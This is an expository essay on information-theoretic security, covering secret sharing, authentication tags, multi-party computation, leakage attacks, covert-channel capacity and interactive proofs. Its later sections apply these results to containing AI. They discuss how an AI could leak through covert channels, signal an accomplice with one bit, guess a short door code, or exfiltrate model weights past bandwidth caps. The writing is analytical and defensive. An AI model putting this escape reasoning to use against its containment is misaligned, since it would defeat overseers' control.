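Now suppose that Eve has stolen only holder 1's share. She knows that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11, and every possible secret has exactly one slope that fits:

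| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The dealer drew each slope with the same probability, so Eve learns nothing about the secret from the share. This is the one-time pad again, with addition modulo 11 in place of exclusive-or and the slope as the key. Like the pad, the scheme needs true randomness. If the dealer refused to use slope 0 because a flat line looked unsafe, Eve could rule out 10 as the secret.

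The same argument works for any threshold k. Somebody who has k − 1 shares and guesses the secret has k points, and exactly one polynomial of degree less than k passes through them, so every guess fits the shares equally well.

George Blakley published a different scheme the same year. Each share is a plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and the secret is the point where enough of them meet.

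According to TU Berlin's *The (t,n)-Threshold Problem*, perfect secrecy requires each share to have at least as much entropy as the secret. If k shares are needed to recover the secret, k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it and one more reveals all of it, so that one share has to make up the whole difference. Splitting a one-gigabyte file among five people therefore takes at least five gigabytes. Encrypting the file with an ordinary cipher and splitting only the short key takes much less space, but the file then has only computational security.

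Some holders can have more shares than others. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. With a threshold of three, the president could act alone, a vice-president would need one colleague, and any three of the other executives could act together.

### Holders who lie

The theorem protects the secret from a group that is too small, but it does not stop one holder from cheating another. Suppose holder 3 hands in 6 instead of 5. Holders 1 and 3 then recover 1 instead of 7, and holder 1 sees nothing wrong. Holder 3 can work out the real secret alone from holder 1's share and its own real share.

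Adding holder 2 gives shares of 10, 2 and 6, but the three possible pairs recover three different secrets, 7, 1 and 5, and nobody can tell which pair is honest. A fourth holder would help, with a share of 7 + 12 = 19, or 8 modulo 11. The points of holders 1, 2 and 4 then lie on one line, which must be the true one because any false line passes through at most one honest point and the liar's. In general, if t holders may lie and the threshold is t + 1, the others can always find the true secret as long as there are at least 3t + 1 holders.

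The other remedy is to attach a one-time authentication tag to each share, which makes a false share detectable by somebody who has the right key. The key consists of two random numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and the tag for a message m is

tag = a·m + b modulo p.

Suppose the dealer picks a = 4 and b = 9. The tag for holder 3's true share, 5, is 20 + 9 = 29, which is 7 modulo 11. The dealer gives the tag to holder 3 and the key to holder 1. To pass off 6 as its share, holder 3 must also produce the tag for 6. Holder 3 knows that 5a + b = 7, which is true of eleven keys, one for each value of a. The tag for 6 is 7 + a, which takes each of the eleven possible values exactly once across those keys, so any guess is right with probability 1/11.

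For a prime p near 2¹²⁸, the forger's chance of success is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. According to notes for a Stanford University cryptography course, this holds however long the forger computes. The reason is the same as in Shamir's scheme, because a message and its tag are a point on a secret line with slope a, and the forger has seen only one point and has to name a second. This authentication scheme also reaches the limit that Maurer proved, since it has p² keys and the forger's chance is 1/p.

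Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter developed tags of this kind in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). If a longer message is cut into ℓ blocks, the forger's chance rises to only ℓ/p.

Each key can safely authenticate only one message. Two tags made with the same a and b give Eve two points on the line, and she can then forge a tag for any message. Brassard's *On Computationally Secure Authentication Tags Requiring Short Secret Shared Keys* describes as a drawback the rather long key that Wegman and Carter's system needs for repeated use, but a long key is unavoidable. According to lecture slides from the University of Oxford, limiting a forger's chance of success to 2⁻ⁿ over ℓ messages requires a key of at least (ℓ + 1)n bits. A thousand messages at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take 100,100 bits, or about 12.5 kilobytes, which is easy to store but has to reach both parties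 in secret.

Authentication tags tolerate a flawed key better than encryption does. Dodis and Miles (2013), in *One-Time MACs, (XOR)Universal hashing, Weak Keys*, prove that if a key of m bits is only as hard to guess as k random bits, the forger's chance rises by a factor of at most 2^(m−k). The one-time pad has no comparable bound. Dodis and Miles also show that a 246-bit key can tag a megabyte with a forgery chance of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If a faulty generator made that key 20 bits less unpredictable, the chance would still be at most 2⁻⁸⁰.

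### Dealers who lie

A dishonest dealer could deliberately hand out 10, 2 and 6, so that the recovered secret depended on which two holders combined their shares. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this by letting the holders check that their shares agree without revealing them. Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced it in 1985 in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults*, for applications such as joint coin flipping and voting.

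A simple version of the check, in our example, uses a second random line, say 2 + 5x, which gives the holders extra shares of 7, 1 and 6. Once everyone has both shares, the holders pick a random multiplier, say 4, and the dealer must publish the first line plus four times the second, which is 4 + x modulo 11. Each holder compares this line with the same combination of their own two shares. Holder 1 computes 10 + 28 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11, and the published line also gives 5 at x = 1. If holder 3's first share had been 6, the sum would be 6 + 24 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11. The published line gives 7 at x = 3, so holder 3 would complain.

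Publishing the combined line reveals nothing about the secret, because the second line masks the first. A dealer who cheats on both lines can make the errors cancel for at most one multiplier, and would have to guess that multiplier in advance.

A dishonest holder might also complain about an honest dealer. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) therefore has the dealer publish the shares of anybody who complains. If more than t holders complain, at least one of them must be honest, so everybody concludes that the dealer cheated and uses 0 as the secret. The paper's check uses many extra polynomials where the example uses one, which makes the chance of error tiny. The paper also gives a slower check that never errs.

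Feldman designed a much more efficient check in which the holders do not have to exchange messages with the dealer. The dealer publishes values that commit to the polynomial, but these hide the secret only while a mathematical problem stays hard. Protection from an unbounded adversary therefore depends on which kind of verifiable sharing a system uses. Neither kind can detect a dealer who consistently shares the wrong key.

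### Thieves who take one share at a time

A secret may have to last for decades, which gives a thief time to collect shares. Shamir noted that the holders can replace all the shares without changing the secret, by switching to a new random polynomial with the same value at 0. Old shares cannot be combined with new ones to recover the secret. Cryptographers later developed this into proactive secret sharing, in which the holders refresh their shares on a schedule.

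In the example, the holders add a random line through the origin, say 5x, whose values at 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 10 and 4. Their shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 4, 1 and 9, which lie on the line 7 + 8x. If a thief took holder 1's old share, 10, and now takes holder 2's new share, 1, the line through those two points gives 8 instead of the secret, 7. The thief has learned nothing about the secret, since every possible secret fits the two stolen shares with exactly one old slope and one new slope. No single person has to choose the line that is added, because each holder can deal shares of a line with secret 0 and everybody can add up the shares they receive.

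With refreshing, the limit on stolen shares applies to each period between refreshes instead of to all time. The holders must also erase their old shares completely, and the thief must be locked out again before the next refresh. A thief who still controls holder 1's computer when the new share arrives can read it. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the thief can break in and whether they can keep their access. A daily refresh may be enough against burglars who need a month to break into each office, but useless against an attacker who can break into three computers in an hour.

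### Computing on shares

In the schemes described so far, the holders must put the secret back together to use it. Multi-party computation lets them calculate with secrets that stay split into shares, and it reveals only the answer.

Shared secrets are easy to add. Suppose the holders also share a second secret, 2, using the line 2 + 4x, which gives them the shares 6, 10 and 3. Each holder adds their two shares, and the results are 5, 1 and 8. These lie on the line 9 + 7x, so the holders now share 9, the sum of the secrets, and nobody has learned either secret.

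Multiplication is harder. If the holders multiply their shares, they get 5, 9 and 4. These lie on a parabola whose value at 0 is 3, the product of 7 and 2 modulo 11, but it takes three points to determine a parabola. After another multiplication, three holders would not be enough. Ben-Or and colleagues therefore add a step after each multiplication in which the holders use fresh randomness and turn the parabola back into a line. Since any computer program can be broken down into additions and multiplications, the method works for every function.

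This also explains the first of their bounds. Suppose the shares must stay secret from any t curious holders, who follow the protocol but pool everything they see. The polynomials then have degree t, a product of two has degree 2t, and determining that product takes 2t + 1 points. The method therefore works as long as fewer than half of the holders are curious.

Ben-Or and colleagues prove that no other method can do better, by reducing the problem to two people who each have a secret bit and want to know only whether at least one of the bits is 1. What each person sends depends on their own bit, their own random choices and the messages so far. The probability of any particular conversation is therefore one factor that depends on Alice's bit times another that depends on Bob's. Writing P(x, y) for that probability when Alice has x and Bob has y, this gives

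P(0,0) × P(1,1) = P(0,1) × P(1,0).

If Alice has a 1, the answer is 1 whatever Bob has, so she must learn nothing about his bit. This means that P(1,0) = P(1,1). By the same reasoning about Bob, P(0,1) = P(1,1). It follows that P(0,0) = P(1,1). The conversation then looks the same whether the answer is 0 or 1, so neither of them can learn the answer from it.

If the bad holders may lie, stay silent or send different messages to different people, perfect security is possible only when they make up less than a third of the group. The example of the liar among three holders shows why a third is too many. In 1988, David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård independently found essentially the same bounds for protocols that allow a tiny chance of error.

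A year later, Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or raised the limit for dishonest holders from a third to a half in *Verifiable secret sharing and multiparty protocols with honest majority* (1989). They used authentication that doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem. It lets honest holders recognise and discard false shares, so they no longer have to outnumber dishonest holders two to one. The security is statistical, because a dishonest holder can still guess an authentication tag. The protocol also needs a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message.

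| Share of holders the adversary controls | What those holders may do | Security | Most bad holders among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Follow the protocol and pool what they see | Perfect | 4 |
| Fewer than a third | Anything | Perfect | 3 |
| Fewer than half | Anything | Statistical, with a broadcast channel | 4 |

### How far the conditions hold

All of these protocols assume private channels between every pair of holders. Five holders form ten pairs, and for information-theoretic security each pair needs its own supply of one-time pads. If the holders send shares over ordinary encrypted connections instead, an adversary who records the traffic and later breaks the encryption gets every share, however high the threshold. The design as a whole then has only computational security, even if the protocol itself is perfectly secure.

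The protocols also assume that messages arrive on time. Without that guarantee, the holders cannot tell an honest holder with a slow connection from a dishonest one who is refusing to answer.

The theorems hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but their most important condition is a limit on how many holders it can corrupt, and nothing in the mathematics enforces that limit. If each of five holders had a 10 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance of losing three or more would be about 0.9 percent. That figure is low mainly because the compromises are assumed to be independent, which they would not be if, for example, all five holders used software with the same flaw.

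These proofs can be wrong. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (Cramer, 1998) reported that one component of Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol was not secure against an adaptive adversary, who decides which holders to corrupt while the protocol is running. Researchers had believed for nine years that the component was secure against such an adversary. The paper supplied a secure and more efficient replacement, so the theorem still holds. But a system built to the original design would have had the weakness, and a capable attacker would certainly be adaptive.

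### When a little leaks from every share

Shamir's theorem covers an adversary who gets some shares in full and learns nothing about the rest. A side channel is more likely to reveal a little about every share. In 2018, Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin proposed a model of this called local leakage. The adversary chooses one yes-or-no question of any kind about each share and learns all n answers. The scheme is resilient if the answers have nearly the same probabilities whatever the secret is.

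How much of the secret can be learned from partial leaks of the shares depends heavily on the arithmetic used to split it. Instead of working modulo a prime, programmers can use a binary field, a number system that suits computers because its elements are strings of bits. *List Recoverable Codes* (2025), a survey, cites a result by Venkatesan Guruswami and Mary Wootters that in such fields one bit from each share can be enough to recover a bit of the secret, and in some cases the whole secret.

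The scheme resists leakage much better modulo a prime. Benhamouda and colleagues proved that it withstands one leaked bit per share if the threshold is at least 0.907n, and by 2025 others had lowered this to 0.668n. Existing methods seemed unable to get below half, but two independent papers did in October 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*, gives an explicit threshold that is below half by one part in 10¹⁴. Sun and Wootters (2026), in *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*, prove a similar result and credit ChatGPT 6-Astra with a key idea in the proof. A month later, Zhang, Wang and Kong (2026), in *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience*, lowered the threshold to 0.489n.

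Thresholds near n/2 matter because protocols that tolerate a curious minority use them. Protocols that tolerate a dishonest third use thresholds near n/3, where the question is still open in general. Benhamouda and colleagues conjectured that a threshold of any fixed fraction of n is enough. Sun and Wootters report that other researchers have recently proved this for nearly every choice of the x-values at which the dealer computes the shares, provided the prime is large enough.

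Jesper Buus Nielsen and Mark Simkin showed, however, that leaking one bit per share breaks the scheme when the threshold is only about n/log n. Their attack is not efficient, but an adversary with unbounded computing power could still carry it out. Hoffmann and Simkin extended the attack to noisy leaks, and it still works when a fixed fraction of the leaked bits are random.

The most worrying result for practice is in *Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026), which proves that leaking about log₂ k bits, plus a constant, from each share reveals the entire secret for any threshold k. The attack is efficient and works on every scheme in which holders recover the secret by adding up multiples of their shares, including Shamir's. Using a larger prime or a higher threshold hardly helps. The leak violates the assumption that the remaining shares stay completely hidden.

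The positive theorems are of little use to a group of five, because they hold only once n is large enough and their proofs are not designed to give useful numbers for small groups. Nguyen also proves that a threshold of (1/2 + δ)n withstands (δ/24) log₂ n leaked bits per share, rounded down. Since δ is less than 1/2, this formula does not allow even one leaked bit per share unless the scheme has more than 2⁴⁸ holders, or about 280 trillion. Real side channels also differ from the model, because they give many noisy measurements instead of one clean answer. Gupta and Mahdavifar (2025), in *On the Security of Linear Secret Sharing with General Noisy Side-Channel Leakage*, study such leaks and describe their work as a step towards closing the gap between theory and practice. For now, a small group that wants information-theoretic security has to keep its shares from leaking at all.

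### Splitting a key or counting approvals

Threshold control is a rule that an action needs at least k of n holders or approvers. Organisations can apply it by splitting a key that the action requires, or by having a machine or an official act only after enough people approve. The two methods look alike, but the theorems apply directly only to splitting the key.

When a key exists only as shares, no device or person has it, and fewer than k holders cannot supply it under any amount of pressure. A system that instead counts approvals gives the counting machine the power to act, so an attacker who takes over that machine needs no approvals. One-time tags could make the approvals impossible to forge, even for an unbounded adversary, but they would not stop someone from altering the machine that checks them.

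Approvals have an advantage over a split key when people have to decide repeatedly. Each approval can apply to a single action, so the approvers can refuse the next one, whereas a reassembled key works for everything it opens as long as it remains valid. In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques with a secret key, and any three executives can insert cards holding their shares into a device that rebuilds the key, signs, and then destroys the key. Shamir pointed out that the device doesn't need protection from inspection, because it contains no secret between uses. It does need protection from tampering, because an altered device could keep the key after the first cheque and sign the rest without the executives.

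Multi-party computation avoids this by letting the holders produce a signature together from their shares without ever rebuilding the key. Systems that do this, called threshold cryptosystems, usually produce ordinary signatures, such as RSA. An attacker who can factor the company's public number can forge its RSA signature without approaching any of the executives, so splitting the key doesn't protect against that attacker.

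Whichever method an organisation uses, raising the threshold makes theft harder but obstruction easier. In a group of n with a threshold of k, any n − k + 1 holders can block an action by refusing or by losing their shares. With a threshold of three of five, it takes three people to act and three to prevent it. With five of five, a thief needs all five shares, but losing one share makes the secret permanently unrecoverable. Shamir saw this tradeoff as a virtue because the owner can choose how large a majority may act and how large a minority may stop it.

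The theorem guarantees only that the key stays secret from any group of holders smaller than the threshold. It does not ensure that three holders who combine their shares have good reasons for doing so, and three honest people who have been deceived will recover the key just as three thieves would.

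## What is proved about physical separation and narrow channels

Secret sharing protects a key only while the shares stay apart. To keep them apart, organisations rely on physical measures such as locked rooms, links that carry very little data, and air gaps, where a computer has no network connection to the outside. People would probably use the same measures to hold an AI. For a few of these measures, exact theorems set limits on how much information can cross a barrier, or how fast, whatever anyone computes on the other side.

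### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that none of the data reaches the program's owner. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but it could still leak the data it needs to do its job. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence.

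Some of the routes Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read later. A less obvious one is the bill that the owner has to receive, because its amount can encode data. Restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but removing it is much harder. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program running at the same time can detect. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, one that carries information though it wasn't designed to.

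Any program is confined if it keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. Lampson called this total isolation and thought it "quite impractical", because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. The alternative is to trust the operating system to block every channel. The customer would specify in advance everything an outsider could observe, including the bill and the load on the machine, and the system would slow the program down or add dummy activity until its behavior matched the specification.

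This works only if the designers know every channel, and Lampson doubted that there would be a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much each covert channel can carry.

### How much a channel can carry

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which a sender can get information through it with as few errors as they like. Shannon worked out the theory in 1948, and Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, apply it to leaks between programs. For a channel where each signal is independent of the last, the capacity is

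C = max [H(X) − H(X | Y)] / E(T),

where X is the signal sent, Y is what the receiver observes and E(T) is the average time a signal takes. The top of the fraction is the amount by which the observation reduces the receiver's uncertainty. The maximum is over every way of choosing how often to send each signal. No code can beat this rate in the long run, whoever designs it.

Noise lowers the capacity but rarely brings it to zero. If noise flips 11 percent of the bits at random, each bit sent still carries half a bit of information. If it flips 49.9 percent, the output looks like pure chance, but each bit sent still carries about 0.000003 bits of information. A sender who transmits a million signals a second would get about three bits a second through.

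Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel whose first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the rate falls towards zero as n grows, and the capacity is zero. Yet a four-bit message arrives without error in 15 ticks. A channel that delivered 100 perfect bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" that takes into account, among other things, the length and accuracy of the message that gets through.

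They also explain why designers seldom manage to close a channel completely. Suppose a public computer sends records to a secret one, and nothing should come back. The public computer can't tell whether a record arrived unless the secret one acknowledges it, and the timing of those acknowledgements can carry secrets out. A strictly one-way link prevents this leak, but records may get lost without anyone noticing.

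*The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government manuals on computer security, suggest limits on channel speed. Designers should remove channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, limit those they can't remove to 1 bit per second where possible, and ignore any slower than 0.1. They can slow a channel down by adding delays or noise. One method blurs the relation between real time and the time that programs can read, which reduced performance by 5 to 6 percent on one system. The manuals state that the two limits do not follow from any specific policy, and their own examples show that a single limit can be very unsuitable.

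### A terabyte and a password

Suppose an AI model takes up one terabyte, and the only link out of the building carries one megabit per second. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying the model takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days. Even a thief with unlimited computing power can't copy it faster, unless the model can be compressed or there is another way out. The same link can carry a twelve-character password, which is 96 bits, in about a tenth of a millisecond.

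A cap limits how much information leaves, but the harm may have little to do with the amount. *The Rainbow Books* compare two cases. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each, and a covert channel leaks 10,000 bits per second. That is 100,000 times the rate the manuals suggest ignoring, but they call the threat negligible because an hour's leakage gives away at most 18 images, less than 0.2 percent of the total. In the second, the system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, the rate the manuals suggest ignoring, leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes. Protecting the key for its lifetime would require a limit of about 0.002 bits per second.

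AI developers have begun to cap outgoing traffic because model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are more like the images. Anthropic announced preliminary controls of this kind in May 2025. It expected the limits to become low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of its network would have great difficulty getting the weights out before being detected. The cap only delays the theft, so someone still has to notice it before the thief finishes, which would take 93 days.

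Caps can also inconvenience customers, who need a model's answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, therefore studied how far those answers can be compressed. In their most extreme method, a weak model (Anthropic's Haiku) attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and a stronger model (Anthropic's Opus) sends back only the ten answers. Haiku then solved some of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve: 23 to 72 percent of them on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

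Much of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 23 percent when Opus answered its questions and 19 percent when it answered them itself. Opus also had the correct solutions when it replied. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much knowledge ten bits can carry, though Opus did pass on some knowledge. In one case, a single "no" corrected Haiku's reading of the phrase "10 times more than".

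Rinberg and colleagues propose a layered design in which the most capable model sends only yes-or-no answers to a weaker one, which writes the text that customers see. They also warn that a thief could use the same methods to convey more information with each bit. How much a bit conveys depends on what the receiver already knows, and two parties with the same model share a great deal of knowledge. An accomplice who had agreed on a plan with the AI beforehand would need only one bit to know when to begin.

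### Limiting what goes in

Input boxing is a proposal to contain an AI by restricting what it can learn, on the grounds that an agent cannot steer events in a world it knows nothing about. Most other containment proposals restrict what the AI can send or do.

The argument builds on a theorem that the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2000. They treated control as the reduction of entropy. A thermostat, for instance, makes the temperature of a room less uncertain. They compared a controller that acts blindly with one that can first observe the system, and proved that

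ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I.

Here ΔH is the largest reduction in the system's entropy that the controller can achieve, and I is the number of bits the controller learns about the system by observing it. Each bit learned lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one extra bit.

For example, a fair coin is tossed and hidden under a cup. A controller can turn the coin over or leave it alone, and its goal is heads. If it doesn't know which side is up, the chance of heads is one half whichever it does. If it learns whether the coin shows tails, it can produce heads every time. That one bit of information lets it remove one bit of uncertainty about the coin.

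Advocates of input boxing apply this to escape. The AI starts with some information, gains more through its inputs and uses some up as it acts. They argue that if the total always stays below what the easiest escape requires, the AI cannot escape, however intelligent it is. They assume the worst case, in which the AI draws every possible conclusion from the information it has.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had considered and rejected a similar claim, that N extra bits of observation allow at most N extra bits of optimisation. A short password can unlock a long message, which may let its reader do far more than the password's length would suggest. The advocates replied that the password helps only because it leads to further information. If the box also keeps out the long message, the AI can use only the password's own bits and what it already knew.

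The reply seems right, but it depends on counting everything the AI already knows. If the box already contains the long message, encrypted with an ordinary short-key cipher, an agent that draws every possible conclusion can probably read it without the password. More importantly, a useful AI has learned from a vast amount of text about people, computers and physics, and may know more than enough to escape before it receives any input. Inputs are also hard to count. The advocates mention that even a crude camera might pick up nearby voices through vibration.

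Nobody knows how to calculate how much information an escape requires, and the amount may be small. A four-digit door code is only about 13 bits, and an AI that knows nothing about it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Limiting the information an AI receives looks more promising for a narrow system that can do its work without knowing much about the world.

### A weak checker and an unbounded prover

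An interactive proof lets a checker with modest computing power test a mathematical claim made by an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. The checker asks random questions, and a lying prover will almost certainly contradict itself.

The central method fits on a page. Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of a formula over all values of its variables, where each variable is 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ terms, too many for the checker to add up. Two variables are enough to show the idea, working modulo 11 as in the secret-sharing examples. Take the formula

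f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy.

The four terms are 1, 3, 4 and 10, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 8.

1. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, as a line in x. The true line is 5 + 8x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The liar needs values that add up to 8, so it has to send a different line, say 6 + 7x.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 4. The liar's line gives 34, which is 1 modulo 11, and the true line gives 4. The liar now has to defend another false claim, that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) is 1.
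3. The checker asks for f(4, y) as a line in y. The true line is 9 + 8y. The liar again needs a different one, say 9 + 5y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and works out f(4, 7) from the formula. The result is 10, but the liar's line gives 0, so the checker rejects the claim.

Two different lines meet in at most one point, so in each round the liar escapes only if the checker happens to pick the one value out of 11 where the false line agrees with the true one. Over two rounds, the liar's chance of escaping is at most 2/11. With 100 variables and a prime near 2¹²⁸, it would be at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. Unlimited computation doesn't help, because the liar must commit to each line before knowing which value the checker will pick.

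Rinberg and colleagues summarise which problems such methods cover. A single written proof that a checker can verify quickly covers the class NP. Letting the checker and the prover exchange messages extends this to the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP. Adi Shamir completed the proof that interaction covers all of PSPACE.

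A person could therefore use a laptop to check, for example, an AI's claim that it had found a winning strategy in certain very complicated games, without having to trust the AI. But the claim must be mathematically exact, and nobody knows how to write "this drug is safe" or "this plan will harm nobody" as a formula.

### Two provers who cannot confer

Police question suspects in separate rooms so that each has to answer without knowing what the other was asked. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson applied this idea to interactive proofs. Their two provers may agree on any strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin.

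The benefit is easy to see in a puzzle. Two provers claim to have filled a three-by-three grid with 0s and 1s so that every row has an even sum and every column an odd one. No such grid exists, because the total would be even when added by rows and odd when added by columns.

A checker who asks a single prover for one row and one column learns nothing, because the prover can invent numbers that fit both. With two provers, the checker asks one for a random row and the other for a random column, and compares the cell where they cross. To be ready for any question, each prover needs a full grid, and the two grids must differ in at least one of the nine cells. The checker picks a differing cell with probability at least 1/9. Over 100 rounds, the provers' chance of passing every round is at most about one in 130,000.

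In 1988, Ben-Or and his co-authors proved that two separated provers can give a zero-knowledge proof of any claim in NP without relying on an unproven assumption. Such a proof convinces the checker that the claim is true and reveals nothing else. With only one prover, the general method assumes that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, because the prover has to commit to hidden values, as if sealing them in envelopes.

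In a later and simpler form of the envelope, the provers share a random key, say 0110, that the checker does not know. The checker sends the first prover a random string, say 1101. To commit to 0, the first prover replies with the key. To commit to 1, it replies with the key combined with the checker's string, 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. Either reply looks random to the checker, for the same reason that a message encrypted with a one-time pad does. Later the second prover opens the envelope by revealing 0110. The checker computes 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101, which is its own string, so it knows the bit was 1. To make the bit look like 0, the second prover would have to name 1011, which depends on a string it has never seen, so its chance of success is 1 in 16. With 128-bit strings, the chance is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

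In 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that a checker with two provers can also verify claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long.

### Separation enforced by the speed of light

All of this fails if the provers can signal to each other, and a very capable pair might find a way to signal through any wall. The physicist Adrian Kent proposed relying on relativity instead. Two checkers stand some distance apart, ask their questions at the same moment and accept only answers that arrive before light could have crossed the distance between them. Neither answer can then depend on the other question, wherever the provers are and whatever equipment they have built. The checkers must trust their own clocks, positions and random numbers, and must keep their questions secret until they ask them.

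Physicists have built several such systems, most of them based in Geneva:

| Year | Distance between the checkers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Geneva to Singapore, about 10,000 km | A sealed bit that lasted 15 milliseconds |
| 2015 | 131 km | A sealed bit that lasted 2 milliseconds |
| 2016 | Within the city of Geneva | A sealed bit that lasted 24 hours |
| 2021 | 60 m, and at least 400 m | A zero-knowledge proof in about a second |

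Light covers 131 kilometres in 0.44 milliseconds, which would normally be the longest a bit could stay sealed at that distance. The 2015 and 2016 experiments exceeded this limit by repeatedly sealing the bit in a chain of rounds. In the 2021 experiment, the provers showed that they could colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points matched, without revealing the colouring. At 60 metres, they had to answer within 0.2 microseconds. The team used off-the-shelf equipment, so relativistic separation is practical over the length of a large building.

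Quantum mechanics lets two separated provers coordinate their answers better than any plan made in advance would allow. Each prover takes one of a pair of entangled particles, whose measurements are linked at any distance. The provers cannot use this link to send a message, so it does not violate the speed-of-light limit. In the grid puzzle, provers who share entangled particles can pass every round and convince the checker that an impossible grid exists.

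A protocol therefore needs a separate proof against entangled provers. The 2015 paper gave one for a single round, but its proof for the chain of rounds covered only attackers without entanglement. The 2021 zero-knowledge proof had the same restriction. A superintelligence might well be good at building quantum devices, so only proofs that allow for entanglement would establish security against it.

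Entanglement can also help the checker. In 2020, five computer scientists proved that if a computer program will eventually stop, a checker can verify this by questioning two entangled provers with unlimited computing power. No computer can determine for every program whether it will stop.

### Attackers with limited memory

Ueli Maurer, who proposed the satellite scheme that relies on limits to Eve's antenna, also devised one that relies on limits to her memory. A source broadcasts random bits faster than anyone can store them. Alice and Bob already share a short key that tells them which positions to record, say 100, and they combine those bits into one new secret bit. If Eve can keep only half of the broadcast, her chance of keeping all 100 bits is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Later theorems cover an Eve who stores any digest of the stream, not just selected bits.

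The protection lasts even if Eve later steals the short key or gains unlimited computing power, because the stream is no longer available. It depends on correctly estimating how much memory she has on the day of the broadcast. If Alice and Bob start without a shared key, they can tolerate a much smaller gap between her memory and theirs. Stefan Dziembowski and Maurer proved in 2004 that an Eve with roughly the square of their memory can then break any such scheme.

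### The argument that containment is undecidable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

No procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then harms people. The new program harms people exactly when T stops on I, so a procedure that could always detect harm could also determine whether T stops.

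Alfonseca and colleagues apply their argument about programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They dismiss formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended, because it works only for restricted classes of programs. In their view, a machine limited in this way could not help with epidemics or poverty.

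The proof is correct, but it concerns a procedure that must judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers need to judge only the particular program they have written. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It also warns that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

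Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a different step, where Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem. Under that theorem, every non-trivial property that depends only on what a program computes is undecidable. Fox argues that containment also depends on how the program computes it. For example, a program might write a secret into its memory and then erase it. Its output would be the same as a harmless program's, but anybody watching the memory could see the secret. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties like that, so Fox considers the question open, though he suspects that containment is undecidable anyway. The objection seems minor, because it doesn't affect the direct argument from the halting problem for harm as Alfonseca and colleagues define it.

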